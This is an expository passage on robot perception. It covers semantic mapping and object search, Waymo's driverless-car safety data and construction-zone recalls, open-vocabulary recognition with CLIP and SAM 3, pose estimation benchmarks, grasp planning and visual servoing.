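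A robot vacuum cleaner is a good starting point because errors in its map rarely do much harm. It is light and slow, it has a bumper, and downward-facing sensors stop it at the top of the stairs. If its map is wrong, it usually misses a patch of carpet. A tall robot carrying a glass of water needs a more accurate map, and that map must also identify rooms, such as the kitchen.

### Maps that record what things are

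A semantic map records what things are as well as where they are. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) describes one made of a stack of flat grids with 5 cm cells. One layer marks obstacles, one marks the area the robot has already seen, and two hold its present and past positions. Each kind of object, such as beds or chairs, has its own layer.

To fill these layers, a neural network first marks the pixels of each object it recognises in the camera image. The program then uses the depth map to convert those pixels into points in space, and the robot's estimated position to locate the points in the building. Finally, it projects the points onto the floor plan. An error in any of the three inputs puts the object in the wrong place.

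With such a map, a robot can search for an object in a building it has never entered. In the classical method, the robot repeatedly drives to the nearest frontier, a boundary between explored and unexplored floor, until it sees the object, regardless of what the object is. *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) replaced that rule with a network that uses the semantic map and the object's name to choose where to look next. After training on the layouts of many homes, the network can use patterns such as toilets being near bathtubs. The system won that year's main simulated competition for object search.

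Both methods are modular. The alternative is an end-to-end system, a single network that turns camera images directly into movements. According to *MOPA* (2023), such networks were nearly perfect in simulation at the simpler task of reaching a point whose relative position they were given.

### Searching real homes

Gervet and colleagues compared the three approaches in six homes the robot had never seen. They tested each approach on 60 searches for a chair, a couch, a potted plant, a toilet, a television or a bed. The robot moved in steps of 25 cm and turns of 30 degrees. A search succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 m of the right kind of object after no more than 200 steps and 20 collisions.

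| Approach | Success in simulation | Success in six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with a learned choice of where to look | 81% | 90% |
| Modular, going to the nearest frontier | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end network | 48% | 23% |

The gap of six searches out of 60 between the two modular systems could be chance, but the gap between either of them and the end-to-end network is far too large to be. In one search for a couch, the learned system arrived in 84 steps. The frontier system took 181, with a detour through the kitchen, and the end-to-end network reached its limit of 20 collisions after 121 steps.

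Gervet and colleagues report that the end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, but those figures come from different versions of the network. The version that scored 77% did best of the four in simulation but failed all ten of its trials in a real home. The version they tested in all six homes had the lowest simulated score, 48%, and the highest score in the real trials.

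The reason was that simulated homes in 2022 did not look much like real ones, and a network that works directly from pixels is sensitive to the difference. A recognition network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard measure in simulation and 0.10 on real images. The modular systems used a recognition network trained on real photographs, and the part that chose where to look received only the semantic map, which looks much the same in simulation and in real homes.

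The learned modular system failed in six of 60 attempts, and depth errors caused five of those failures. Some came from reflections in mirrors and televisions. In others, noise in the depth readings closed a doorway on the map, so the robot treated the room behind it as out of reach. None came from failing to recognise the object, although recognising six common kinds of furniture is an easy test. The experiment didn't test visual SLAM, because the robot found its own position with a laser scanner.

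Systems from 2026 accept requests in ordinary words, so a search is no longer limited to a fixed list of objects. *OpenFrontier* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to estimate which frontier is most likely to lead to the target. On a four-legged Spot robot in a large indoor space, with no map beforehand, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with five different targets. With only ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The result also can't be ranked against the 90% from 2022, because the requests were freer and the space was different.

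A robot finds things faster when it remembers where it saw them. In *LocalNav* (2026), a robot starting in the bathroom of a real apartment had to find a sofa, a piano, a bathtub and a person sitting at a table, in that order. The sofa and the piano took the longest because they were in rooms it had not explored. It had recorded the bathtub at the start, so it went straight back to it. Another robot using the same system found "a chair with a person sitting on it", a request that depends on how the chair and the person are related as well as on what they are.

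End-to-end networks have improved a great deal since 2022. *ABot-N0* (2026) uses only colour images, without depth readings or a position estimate. On a simulated test with kinds of object that were not in its training data, its success rate was 13.2% higher than that of the earlier system MTU3D. Its rate fell by only 1.3% between familiar and new kinds, compared with 14.2% for MTU3D. *VLingNav* (2026) reports a network that ran on a real robot in homes, offices and outdoors with the same weights it had in simulation. The end-to-end network of 2022 had failed at this move from simulation to a real robot. Over 20 trials, the *VLingNav* network found places shown in a photograph more often than a rival method did in each setting. However, *WildOS* (2026), which concerns outdoor search, describes end-to-end systems as often struggling outside simulation and lacking the safety guarantees that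 field robots need. No test from 2026 has repeated the 2022 comparison at the same scale in unfamiliar homes.

### Driverless cars as the largest test

Driverless cars have navigated by sensors over far greater distances than any indoor robot. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American service. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones, and covers the surroundings up to 500 m away (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. The new system began driving without anyone at the wheel in 2026.

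Waymo's cars find their exact position by matching live sensor data to detailed maps that the company has made in advance, according to Automotive Dive. They therefore start with the layout of every street they serve and do not have to explore, unlike a household robot in a new home.

Waymo's cars have a good safety record on city streets. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Pedestrians were hurt in 7 crashes, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

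These are the company's own calculations, although it publishes the data and has described the methods in peer-reviewed papers. The human figure for injury crashes is adjusted upward to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million earlier miles and a broader set of crashes, including all those serious enough to report to the police. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but higher in Austin.

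The figures for human drivers in Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, where the company had its worst navigation problems of 2026. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into active roadworks. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.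 Waymo stopped freeway rides, changed the software and resumed on 25 June.

The failures returned in the autumn, when the company recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. In one, three cars entered roadworks on US Route 101, and a day later another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo restricted where the cars could drive on 6 November, but three more entered a closed lane on the 9th. On 11 November California banned its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. The state found that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November the company still had no permanent fix, as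 Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Better distance measurement would probably not have prevented the incident in May. The cars drove between the cones without a reported collision, so they had presumably detected the cones as objects. A map that recorded only solid objects would show the gap between two cones as free space. A driver has to know that a row of cones closes the whole lane, including the gaps.

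Other faults involved memory or the response to something the car had seen. Báo Mới's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes a car that stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the software did not retain the officer's signal, and the car set off and hit another vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop.

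Stopping is not always safe either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stood still for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*.

Such scenes are a small part of the driving. Waymo told Fox Business, in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, that its cars pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, a figure that does not separate freeways from streets. The cars can therefore drive very well on average and still have a serious weakness in one kind of scene. Because all the cars run similar software, they also tend to fail together, whereas seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks on the same day.

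### What is still hard indoors

A home has no lane markings or traffic police, and speeds are low. But it has no professionally made map, and people rearrange it every day.

Stairs going down are hard to see from a distance. If the steps are 18 cm high and 28 cm deep and the camera is 1 m above the floor, the top edge hides every step until the camera is about 1.5 m away from it. Until then, the robot sees the floor end and something farther away beyond it, which can look much like a patch of missing depth readings. A cautious program treats floor it can't see as a drop, but then it also stops for dark rugs and shiny tiles where the sensor fails.

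Low clutter on the floor is hard to detect from height measurements alone. For the stereo camera in the earlier example, the error in the measured height of a spot on the floor 2 m ahead is roughly 7 mm, about the thickness of a power cable. If the program ignores anything that low, the robot may drive over the cable, but if the program includes it, noise will fill the map with false obstacles. Recognising the cable in the colour image helps if the network has learned what loose cables look like.

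The same noise also affects narrow gaps. A 50 cm robot has 15 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway, which is three cells of a 5 cm grid. If false readings mark those cells as occupied, the doorway disappears from the map, as it did in some of the failures of 2022. Looking again from straight ahead often restores it, so a robot should do that before it stops trying to reach the room.

The grid assumes that a cell stays the same between readings, which isn't true when people move around. Someone walking down a hallway can leave a trail of cells marked as occupied, and a group standing around the robot hides the points it uses to find its position. Robots therefore track people separately and keep them out of the permanent map. They also have to remember people who have gone out of view. A robot that forgets a child who has run behind a sofa makes the same error as the car that lost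 sight of the police officer.

Collecting more evidence can make the map worse when there is a glass door. A laser beam that passes through the glass counts as evidence that the cells along its path are empty, including the cell that contains the door. If each pass alone gives a 30% probability that the cell is occupied, ten passes lower the estimate from 50% to about 0.02%. Combining readings normally makes the grid more reliable, but these readings all share the same error, so each one makes the estimate less accurate. Sound bounces off glass, so a cheap ultrasonic sensor can detect a door that cameras and lasers miss. The homeowner can also mark the door on the map by hand.

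## Recognising objects, their parts and their condition

A map can show that something solid stands on the kitchen counter. To make tea, a robot also has to recognise it as a kettle, find its handle, lid and switch, and tell whether there is water in it. Naming and outlining the kettle is the easiest part, and computers now do it well in most clear photographs. Finding the handle is harder because the handle is small and has no sharp boundary with the body. A robot with an ordinary camera sometimes cannot tell from outside whether a steel kettle is full or hot.

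### From plain bricks to photographs

In July 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over the summer. Papert's memo, *The Summer Vision Project*, called for programs that would divide a picture into likely objects and likely background, and then name the objects from a known vocabulary. The students were to start with balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on an even background. In August they were to move on to cigarette packets and batteries, then to tools and cups. Computers could not dependably name tools and cups in ordinary photographs until about fifty years later.

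Robots of the early 1970s still worked with simple shapes. In 1970 one at MIT looked at a small structure of blocks and built a copy from spare ones. Its program found straight edges, joined them into corners and worked out which faces belonged to the same block. This method was of little use for curved objects such as cups. In 1973 Freddy II, a robot at the University of Edinburgh, assembled a toy car and a toy boat from loose wooden parts, which it recognised by their outlines. When the parts lay in a heap, it pushed its hand through them to spread them out.

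By about 2010 robots could find a few dozen particular objects on a table. Their software stored distinctive points from photographs of each object, such as a cereal box, and looked for the same arrangement in the camera image. This worked for printed packaging but failed for a plain white mug, which has almost no distinctive points. Recognising kinds of objects was less reliable. A leading detector of the time scored 33% on a benchmark with 20 everyday kinds, where 100% means finding every object with no false alarms. Finding hundreds of kinds was still a research goal in 2013.

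ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, made rapid progress possible. In its annual competition, programs trained on 1.2 million photographs, then chose five of 1,000 possible labels for the main object in each new photograph. The best program got all five wrong on 28% of photographs in 2010 and 26% in 2011. A neural network cut this error rate to 15% in 2012, and one with many more layers reached 3.6% in 2015. A person who had practised with the labels had an error rate of about 5%.

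Finding every object on a crowded table is harder than labelling a photograph. In early 2015 even the best detectors failed much of the time, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can household robots recognise objects?* In an MIT experiment it describes, which used 20 to 30 images of the same cluttered table, a program that combined the views recognised four times as many objects as one that used a single view. The hard part was matching the objects in one image to those in the next. With three objects in one view and four in the other, an exact calculation had to consider 304 sets of matches, because the detector might be wrong and some objects might be out of sight. The MIT team found a shortcut that needed 32 comparisons.

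### Matching pictures to words

A network trained for the ImageNet competition could give only the 1,000 labels on its list. Open-vocabulary recognition, which finds objects named in ordinary words, removes that limit. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their captions. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a second network turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both until a picture and its own caption produce similar lists, while a picture and someone else's caption produce different ones. The measure of similarity is

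similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where *a* is the list for the picture and *b* the list for the words. To look for a garlic press, the program converts those two words into numbers and compares them with the picture, with no further training.

CLIP compares words with a whole picture, but a robot also has to identify which pixels belong to the object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from Meta that outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase such as "striped cat". An image encoder converts each small area of the image into numbers, and further layers adjust those numbers according to the phrase. The network then generates a set of candidates, each with a box, a score for how well it fits the phrase, and a mask that marks its pixels.

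A separate part of the network estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the image at all:

final score = P(something matches) × P(this candidate matches, if something does)

The program gives one score for whether the named object is in the picture at all and another for whether a candidate region shows it, then multiplies the two. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the candidate gets 0.72 and passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If the first score is 0.3, the candidate gets 0.24 and the program drops it. Carion and colleagues separated the two judgements because recognising what is present draws on the whole scene, while locating it depends on local detail. They also trained the network on phrases for absent things that are easily confused with something in the picture. In a shorter training run, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the accuracy of the presence judgement from 0.44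 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

SAM 3's highest-quality training data covered 5.2 million images and 4 million different phrases. AI models proposed phrases and checked many of the outlines, so people could focus on correcting failures. The main test combines how well a system recognises whether the named thing is in the image with how well it outlines it. SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people. People score well below 100 because they disagree about what a phrase covers, for example whether "mirror" includes the frame. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre chip. In Meta's newer *SAM 3.1*, objects tracked at the same time now share a memory.

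In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026), SAM 3 found 92% of objects named by short, general phrases, but far fewer when the requests were longer and more complex. Methods that used a language model did about equally well on both kinds of request. Carion and colleagues had already combined SAM 3 with a language model, which gives it short phrases, checks the resulting outlines and tries again until they fit the request. On a test of requests that require reasoning, the average overlap with the correct region was 74%, compared with 61% for the best earlier method.

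Other models output points instead of masks. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, takes images and text and can answer with the coordinates of a pixel. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* lists the model's abilities, which include pointing and judging whether a task has succeeded. The pixel's coordinates and its distance from the depth map are enough to press a button, but to close a gripper around a jar, the robot also needs the jar's outline, which shows how wide it is.

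### Why robot cameras are harder

People usually photograph a mug upright, in focus and in the middle of the picture. A camera on a robot's wrist may see the same mug from above, half hidden behind a cereal box, and the camera may be moving. If the example camera from the earlier sections turns at 30 degrees per second with an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the image blurs by about 7 pixels.

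Image recognition once became much less accurate when objects were seen from unusual angles. ObjectNet, a test that MIT researchers released in 2019, consists of photographs of household objects in odd positions and unusual places. A standard network that labelled 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly labelled only 33% correctly on ObjectNet. CLIP also scored 76% on ImageNet but reached 72% on ObjectNet, so training on a much wider range of pictures prevented most of the drop in accuracy.

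SAM 3 still does worse on footage from robots and wearable cameras than on ordinary photographs. It scored 70.1 on ordinary photographs of objects, 45.6 on video from robot arms and 38.6 on video from head-mounted cameras. The three sets used different phrases and have no human scores, so the drop may partly reflect harder questions. In another SAM 3 test, which does have human scores, the model's score fell from 50.8 on YouTube clips to 36.4 on video from smart glasses, and the human score fell from 71.2 to 58.5. Most of the model's drop in that test therefore probably came from scenes that are harder or more ambiguous for people too.

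Near-identical objects are a clearer weakness. In *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation*, Meng, Qin and colleagues (2026) photographed 30 cans, cups, lids and boxes with a robot's wrist camera against various backgrounds. The 600 standard images showed about two of the objects each, and 400 harder ones showed about three, with more of them partly hidden. For every image, the researchers prompted SAM 3 to find each of the 30 objects in turn from a description of its colour, type, brand and material. An object counted as found if SAM 3's outline and the true outline overlapped by at least half of their combined area.

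They then taught the system each object separately, using up to 60 phone pictures of it on a plain background. They cut the object out of these pictures and pasted it into artificial scenes with the other objects. About 15 minutes of training on one graphics card produced a replacement for the text description, without changing SAM 3 itself.

| | From a text description | After learning the object |
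|---|---|---|
| Objects found, standard images | 72% | 95% |
| Objects found, harder images | 59% | 85% |
| Outlines that were correct, standard images | 76% | 93% |
| Outlines that were correct, harder images | 54% | 87% |
| Absent objects correctly rejected, standard images | 81% | 93% |
| Absent objects correctly rejected, harder images | 86% | 93% |

With text alone, SAM 3 would have sent the robot to a wrong or badly outlined object almost half the time in the harder images. The improvement from training may be smaller in a real kitchen, where a new brand of juice could confuse the system, because it learned to tell each object from the 29 others in the test. A can's brand and flavour aren't visible from directly above, so the robot has to look at it from the side.

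Better recognition also helped the robot succeed at its tasks more often. When similar objects were next to the target, three controllers without the learned descriptions succeeded in 13 to 50% of attempts at tasks such as putting a can in a box. Across all the main trials, including easier ones with no similar objects nearby, one type of controller succeeded in 38 of 90 attempts without the new visual system and 85 of 90 with it.

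Distinctive objects are much easier to recognise. In the simulated tabletop scenes of *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), SAM 3's outline of a blue soup can overlapped the true one by about 95%, but it sometimes failed to detect a brown bottle of barbecue sauce. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) tested SAM 3 on driving scenes, where it found 93.5% of buses and 90.6% of cars but a lower share of small or rare objects, and mislabelled some of the objects it outlined.

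A robot could make up for many of these errors by looking again, if it could tell when it needed to. A detector's confidence score is a poor signal for this. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), the score from Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, could stay high while the object disappeared behind clutter, and could fall while the object was still in view. The benefit of moving the camera was 88 points when measured by the true geometry of the scene, but only 8 when measured by the confidence score.

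### Nudging objects apart

When two boxes of the same colour touch, a single picture may not show the boundary between them. A robot can find it by pushing one of the boxes. In *rt-RISeg* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm pushed objects 2 cm at a time while a camera on its wrist recorded colour and depth. The program measures how each pixel moves between images and subtracts the movement caused by the camera, which leaves the movement of the objects.

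The program can't simply group pixels that have moved the same distance. If a push turns a mug by 5 degrees, a point 2 cm from the pivot moves 1.7 mm and a point 6 cm away moves 5.2 mm. But every point on a rigid object obeys the same equation:

v = v₀ + ω × r

Here *v* is the point's velocity and *r* its position. All points on an object share the same rate of turn, ω, and the same *v₀*, the velocity the object would have at the origin if it extended that far. The program estimates ω and *v₀* from each of many sets of three neighbouring points and assigns sets with matching values to the same object. It then spreads each object's label to nearby pixels that move similarly. To keep the motions distinct, it avoids pushing one object straight into another.

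The test used 20 scenes, each with four to six toy foods or patterned animals close together. After three to five pushes per scene, the program outlined 75.1% of the objects accurately. Two networks that worked from still images reached 45 to 50%, and the pushing method overtook them after two or three pushes. Its outlines were rough at the edges, but when Qian and colleagues gave them as hints to the original Segment Anything network of 2023, a forerunner of SAM 3, the boundary score rose from 52 to 75.

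That 2023 network, without the hints, was also one of the two methods used for comparison, so SAM 3 might narrow the gap. The researchers had chosen toys that were especially hard to tell apart by shape and colour. Pushing also takes time, and a 2 cm push that is harmless to a toy could knock over a wine glass. *MotionBits* (2026) provides hand-drawn outlines for 270 videos of robot arms pushing, grasping and moving things, so that methods can be compared without a robot.

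### Handles, lids and buttons

Once a robot has found a cupboard, it needs to find the part that opens it. An affordance is an action that an object or part allows the robot to take, such as pulling a handle, lifting a lid or pressing a button. Affordances depend on the robot as well as the object, since a recessed grip made for fingertips may be too narrow for a gripper.

Parts take up few pixels. In the example camera's image, a cupboard handle 12 mm thick is about 4 pixels wide from 2 m away and 17 pixels wide from 0.5 m. A 3 mm seam between two drawer fronts is 2 pixels wide from 1 m, and a dark line printed on the wood would look much the same. The robot should therefore find the cupboard from across the room, then move closer to look for the handle.

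If a pointing model's answer is off by 10 pixels, the target is off by 7 mm at a distance of half a metre. That is acceptable for a pan handle 25 mm wide, but a robot aiming for the centre of a button 10 mm wide would miss the button.

Parts also have vague boundaries, because nothing marks where a jug stops and its handle begins. Even a perfect outline wouldn't show how the part moves. A cupboard door with a handle in the middle could swing left, swing right or slide, and the hinges are often out of sight. People guess from experience and revise the guess if the door doesn't move, and a robot can do the same if it pulls gently.

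Recent models consider what a robot can do with an object. Briefly's *DeepMind Release Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for Embodied Reasoning* describes a model that could respond to "point at any object you can pick up" by considering size and weight. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the next version, ER 1.6, was better at pointing. However, general pointing scores are weak evidence of how often a model would find a concealed drawer grip. There is also much less evidence on recognising parts than on recognising whole objects.

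### Full, clean, locked, folded or hot

A mug can be empty, full of coffee or full of soap suds, and each calls for a different action. A robot can sometimes tell an object's condition from the image it already has, but otherwise it has to move the camera, touch the object or use another sensor.

| Condition | What an ordinary camera can use | What the robot can do if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full or empty | The liquid level through glass, or a view in from above | Lift the container and measure its weight |
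| Clean or dirty | Stains, crumbs and dull patches | Turn the object under a light |
| Locked or unlocked | The position of a bolt or latch | Try the handle gently |
| Folded or crumpled | The outline and visible layers | Lift a corner |
| Hot or cold | Steam, a glowing ring or an indicator light | Use a thermal camera or a temperature sensor |

Web pictures are also less useful for training here. A caption is more likely to mention a mug than that the mug is empty. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* that web data gives robots broad knowledge of meaning and common sense but nothing about contact or its consequences. For example, a network may have trained on a million pictures of doors without any record of which ones opened when pulled.

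An object's condition is easiest to read from a dial or display, because people design these to be seen. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post from a company that sells data-labelling tools, reports that ER 1.5 succeeded at reading instruments 23% of the time and ER 1.6 succeeded 86% of the time. The rate rose to 93% when ER 1.6 could zoom in, point to the needle and the marks, and calculate the reading from the distances between them. Boston Dynamics' Spot robots have used ER 1.6 since April 2026 to read pressure gauges on patrols of industrial sites.

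Judging how far a task has got is harder. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a test in which the model places each frame of a video in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and did better than the other leading models in the company's comparison. It was more successful at finding the frame in which a particular event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. If a robot pours at 50 ml per second, that is about a fifth of a 250 ml glass, so it would have to pour slowly or stop early and top up.

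### A two-year-old as the yardstick

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, has long used young children as a benchmark for robot vision. In the mid-2000s he said that robots had become good at navigation but that none "really understands the objects they encounter outside of the lab" (The Scientist, *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*). The object recognition of a two-year-old was one of four research goals he had set, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007).

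In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks explains what it would take to match a two-year-old at recognising objects. A two-year-old recognises a chair with an odd number of legs or a strange shape, and can see that a rock would do as a seat. After seeing one giraffe, whether a toy, a drawing or a live animal, the child will recognise giraffes in every other form. When Brooks held up a key during a talk and asked a two-year-old in the audience what it was, she told him, with some scorn, that it was a key, though she had never seen that one before.

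Brooks wanted people to judge competence through long experience with a system and deliberately avoided defining a test, so there is no score to compare. Current systems have probably reached the goal for naming familiar kinds of things in unfamiliar shapes. The standard network that scored 76% on ImageNet photographs recognised only 25% of the objects in a set of sketches, but CLIP recognised 60% of them in 2021. But CLIP's training pictures included many drawings so, unlike a child, it did not have to generalise from photographs to drawings by itself. SAM 3's training covered 4 million phrases, whereas a typical two-year-old says a few hundred words.

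Vision systems are still weak at learning from one example. SAM 3 can take a box around one object as an example and find others like it, but in the published test the example came from the same image as the objects to be found. That is much easier than recognising a live giraffe after seeing a toy one. The system that Meng and colleagues built used up to 60 photographs and 15 minutes of training to learn to recognise a single drinks can.

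It is harder to assess how well a robot can judge what an unfamiliar object could be used for. Models that can point to anything a robot could pick up have part of this ability, and a language model can explain why a flat rock would work as a seat. A robot would also have to check that the rock was dry and stable, as a child does by sitting on it.

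## Guiding the hand by sight

Once a robot has outlined a kettle in its camera image, it has to decide where to put its fingers, move them there and check whether the kettle has moved with them. If it has a three-dimensional model of the kettle, it can estimate the kettle's pose and use a grasp that someone worked out for that model. Otherwise it can search the depth map for any shape that fits between its fingers. Both methods start with a slightly wrong estimate, so it helps if the robot keeps looking while its hand moves.

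### Estimating an object's pose

One successful method of estimating pose works by matching points. Software first draws the model from many directions and computes a list of numbers for each small patch of its surface, describing its appearance and local shape. It computes similar lists for points inside the object's outline in the camera image, and pairs each point with the most similar patch. Each pair links a point *mᵢ* on the model to a measured point *pᵢ* in the room. The program then looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that minimise

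Σ |R mᵢ + t − pᵢ|²

Many pairs are wrong, because one corner of a box looks much like another. The program therefore takes a few pairs at random, calculates the pose they imply and counts how many other pairs fit it. After many tries, it keeps the pose that fits the most pairs, then makes small adjustments to that pose until the model's surface fits the depth map.

A faster method compares the camera image with pictures of the model in many poses and picks the closest. It then calculates how the pixels of that picture would have to shift to match the camera image, and uses those shifts to correct the pose.

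Both methods competed in the BOP challenge (short for Benchmark for Object Pose), which researchers have run since 2017. Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues (2025), in *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation*, explain how it scores errors. One measure takes the point on the object's surface that the estimate misplaces most:

error = min over S of ( max over x of |P̂x − PSx| )

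Here *x* is a point on the model, *P̂* is the estimated pose and *P* is the true one. *S* ranges over the rotations that leave the object looking the same, such as turning a plain glass about its axis. A second measure gives the error in pixels, and a third compares only the visible surface.

An estimate counts as correct if its error is below a limit, and the score is the share of correct estimates, averaged over several limits. The ten limits for error in space range from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter, but even 10% was too loose for grasping the drinking glass.

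The best score for objects in the training data rose from 56.9 out of 100 in the early rounds to 85.6 in 2023. The organisers then moved on to new objects, for which the software gets a 3D model and five minutes to prepare on one graphics card.

| Entry for new objects with a 3D model | Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2023 | 67.4 | 34.6 s |
| Best of the 2024 challenge | 82.1 | 24.9 s |
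| Best by mid-November 2026 (entered in March) | 84.5 | 50.8 s |
| Fast entry, November 2024 | 75.9 | 0.8 s |
| Fast entry, February 2026 | 80.6 | 0.7 s |

The latest figures come from BOP's public results table. Entrants time their software on their own computers, so the times are only roughly comparable. Top accuracy has risen by just 2.4 points since 2024, but software can now nearly match that year's best score in under a second.

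Scores differ greatly between the scenes that make up the average. The leading entry scored 91.5 on a set of household objects and 73.5 on cartons and cups heaped in a bin. Depth data also matters a great deal, since no complete entry that used colour images alone had passed 68.2.

Part of the remaining error comes from finding the object in the image, which happens before pose estimation. Nguyen and colleagues call this step the main bottleneck. The best 2024 detector scored 52.0 on new objects, compared with 79.8 for a detector trained on the objects in the test.

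Extra views can help a lot. BOP's results for industrial parts list one system in single-view and multi-view versions. Its average score rose from 71.4 to 83.4 with the extra views. On one of the three sets of images it rose from 60.8 to 92.6, but on another it stayed at 74.4.

R6D (2025), the workshop that hosts the challenge, points out that factories usually have a 3D model of each part. Nobody has one for a jug that a family bought on holiday. In the version of the challenge without models, the software learns the object from a video in which a camera moves around it or someone turns it in their hands. The software can build a 3D model from the video or compare the new image with the recorded views.

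Nobody entered the contest for estimating poses without object models in 2024. By May 2026, according to BOP, the best score was 50.8, compared with 58.7 on the same images for systems given a model. These scores also penalise false detections, so they can't be compared with the 84.5 above. The images seem to be harder too. One 2024 system, given a model in both cases, scored 50.4 on the older images and 31.2 on these, many of which come from head-mounted cameras.

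In the 2026 challenge, software now has to locate things from descriptions in ordinary language, such as "the object carried by the person" (R6D, 2026).

### Finding a grasp without a model

A robot that only has to pick up an object does not need to estimate the object's pose. Seven numbers describe a grasp for a two-finger gripper: three for position, three for orientation and one for opening width. A program can propose thousands of grasps over the visible surface and reject those where the object is too wide for the gripper or a finger would hit a neighbouring object.

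The robot also has to reject grasps that would slip. A two-finger grasp holds if the line between the contact points is less than arctan(μ) from the perpendicular to the surface at both points, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With a μ of 0.4, the limit is about 22 degrees. The fingers can hold a box by its opposite sides, but a cone gripped by its sloping sides may slip out.

A depth map misses half of an object's surface and is noisy for the rest, so researchers train networks to estimate from the visible part whether a grasp will hold. Dex-Net 2.0, developed in Berkeley in 2017, learned from 6.7 million simulated examples and chose a grasp in 0.8 seconds. In a test on 40 new household objects, 68 of the 69 grasps it rated reliable succeeded. AnyGrasp, a later system that OK-Robot used, succeeded in 93.3% of attempts while clearing bins of more than 300 new objects, at over 900 picks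 an hour.

These results show that a robot can often pick up a rigid object without knowing what it is. But it may hold the object in a way that makes the next step impossible. A robot holding a mug by its handle cannot hang it from a hook by that handle, and a robot holding a knife by the blade cannot cut with it. The robot can limit its search for a grip to a part it has recognised, such as the knife's handle, but then it again has to solve the difficult problem of recognising parts.

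### Correcting the approach

Visual servoing means steering a movement by comparing successive camera images with the desired view. Suppose a camera sits on the robot's wrist, and the object should appear at a certain place in the image when the hand is lined up. If it appears *e* pixels to the right of that place, the hand should move right at a speed of

v = λ Z e / f

*Z* and *f* are again the distance and the focal length, and λ sets how fast the robot removes the error. The full version handles all six directions of movement and rotation:

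v = −λ L⁺ (s − s*)

In this version, *s* lists the positions of several points in the current image, *s** lists their desired positions, and the matrix *L* describes how each point shifts when the camera moves. *L⁺* does the reverse, giving the camera movement that produces a desired shift.

A moderate error in the estimated distance to an object changes how quickly the hand lines up with it, but hardly affects where the hand ends up. If the example camera, with a focal length of 700 pixels, is 10 cm from the glass and the glass appears 56 pixels off centre, the hand is 8 mm out of line. A robot that removes 30% of the remaining error after each image is within 1.3 mm after five images. If its estimate of the distance is 20% too short, it removes only 24% each time and is still 2 mm off after five images, but a few more images fix that.

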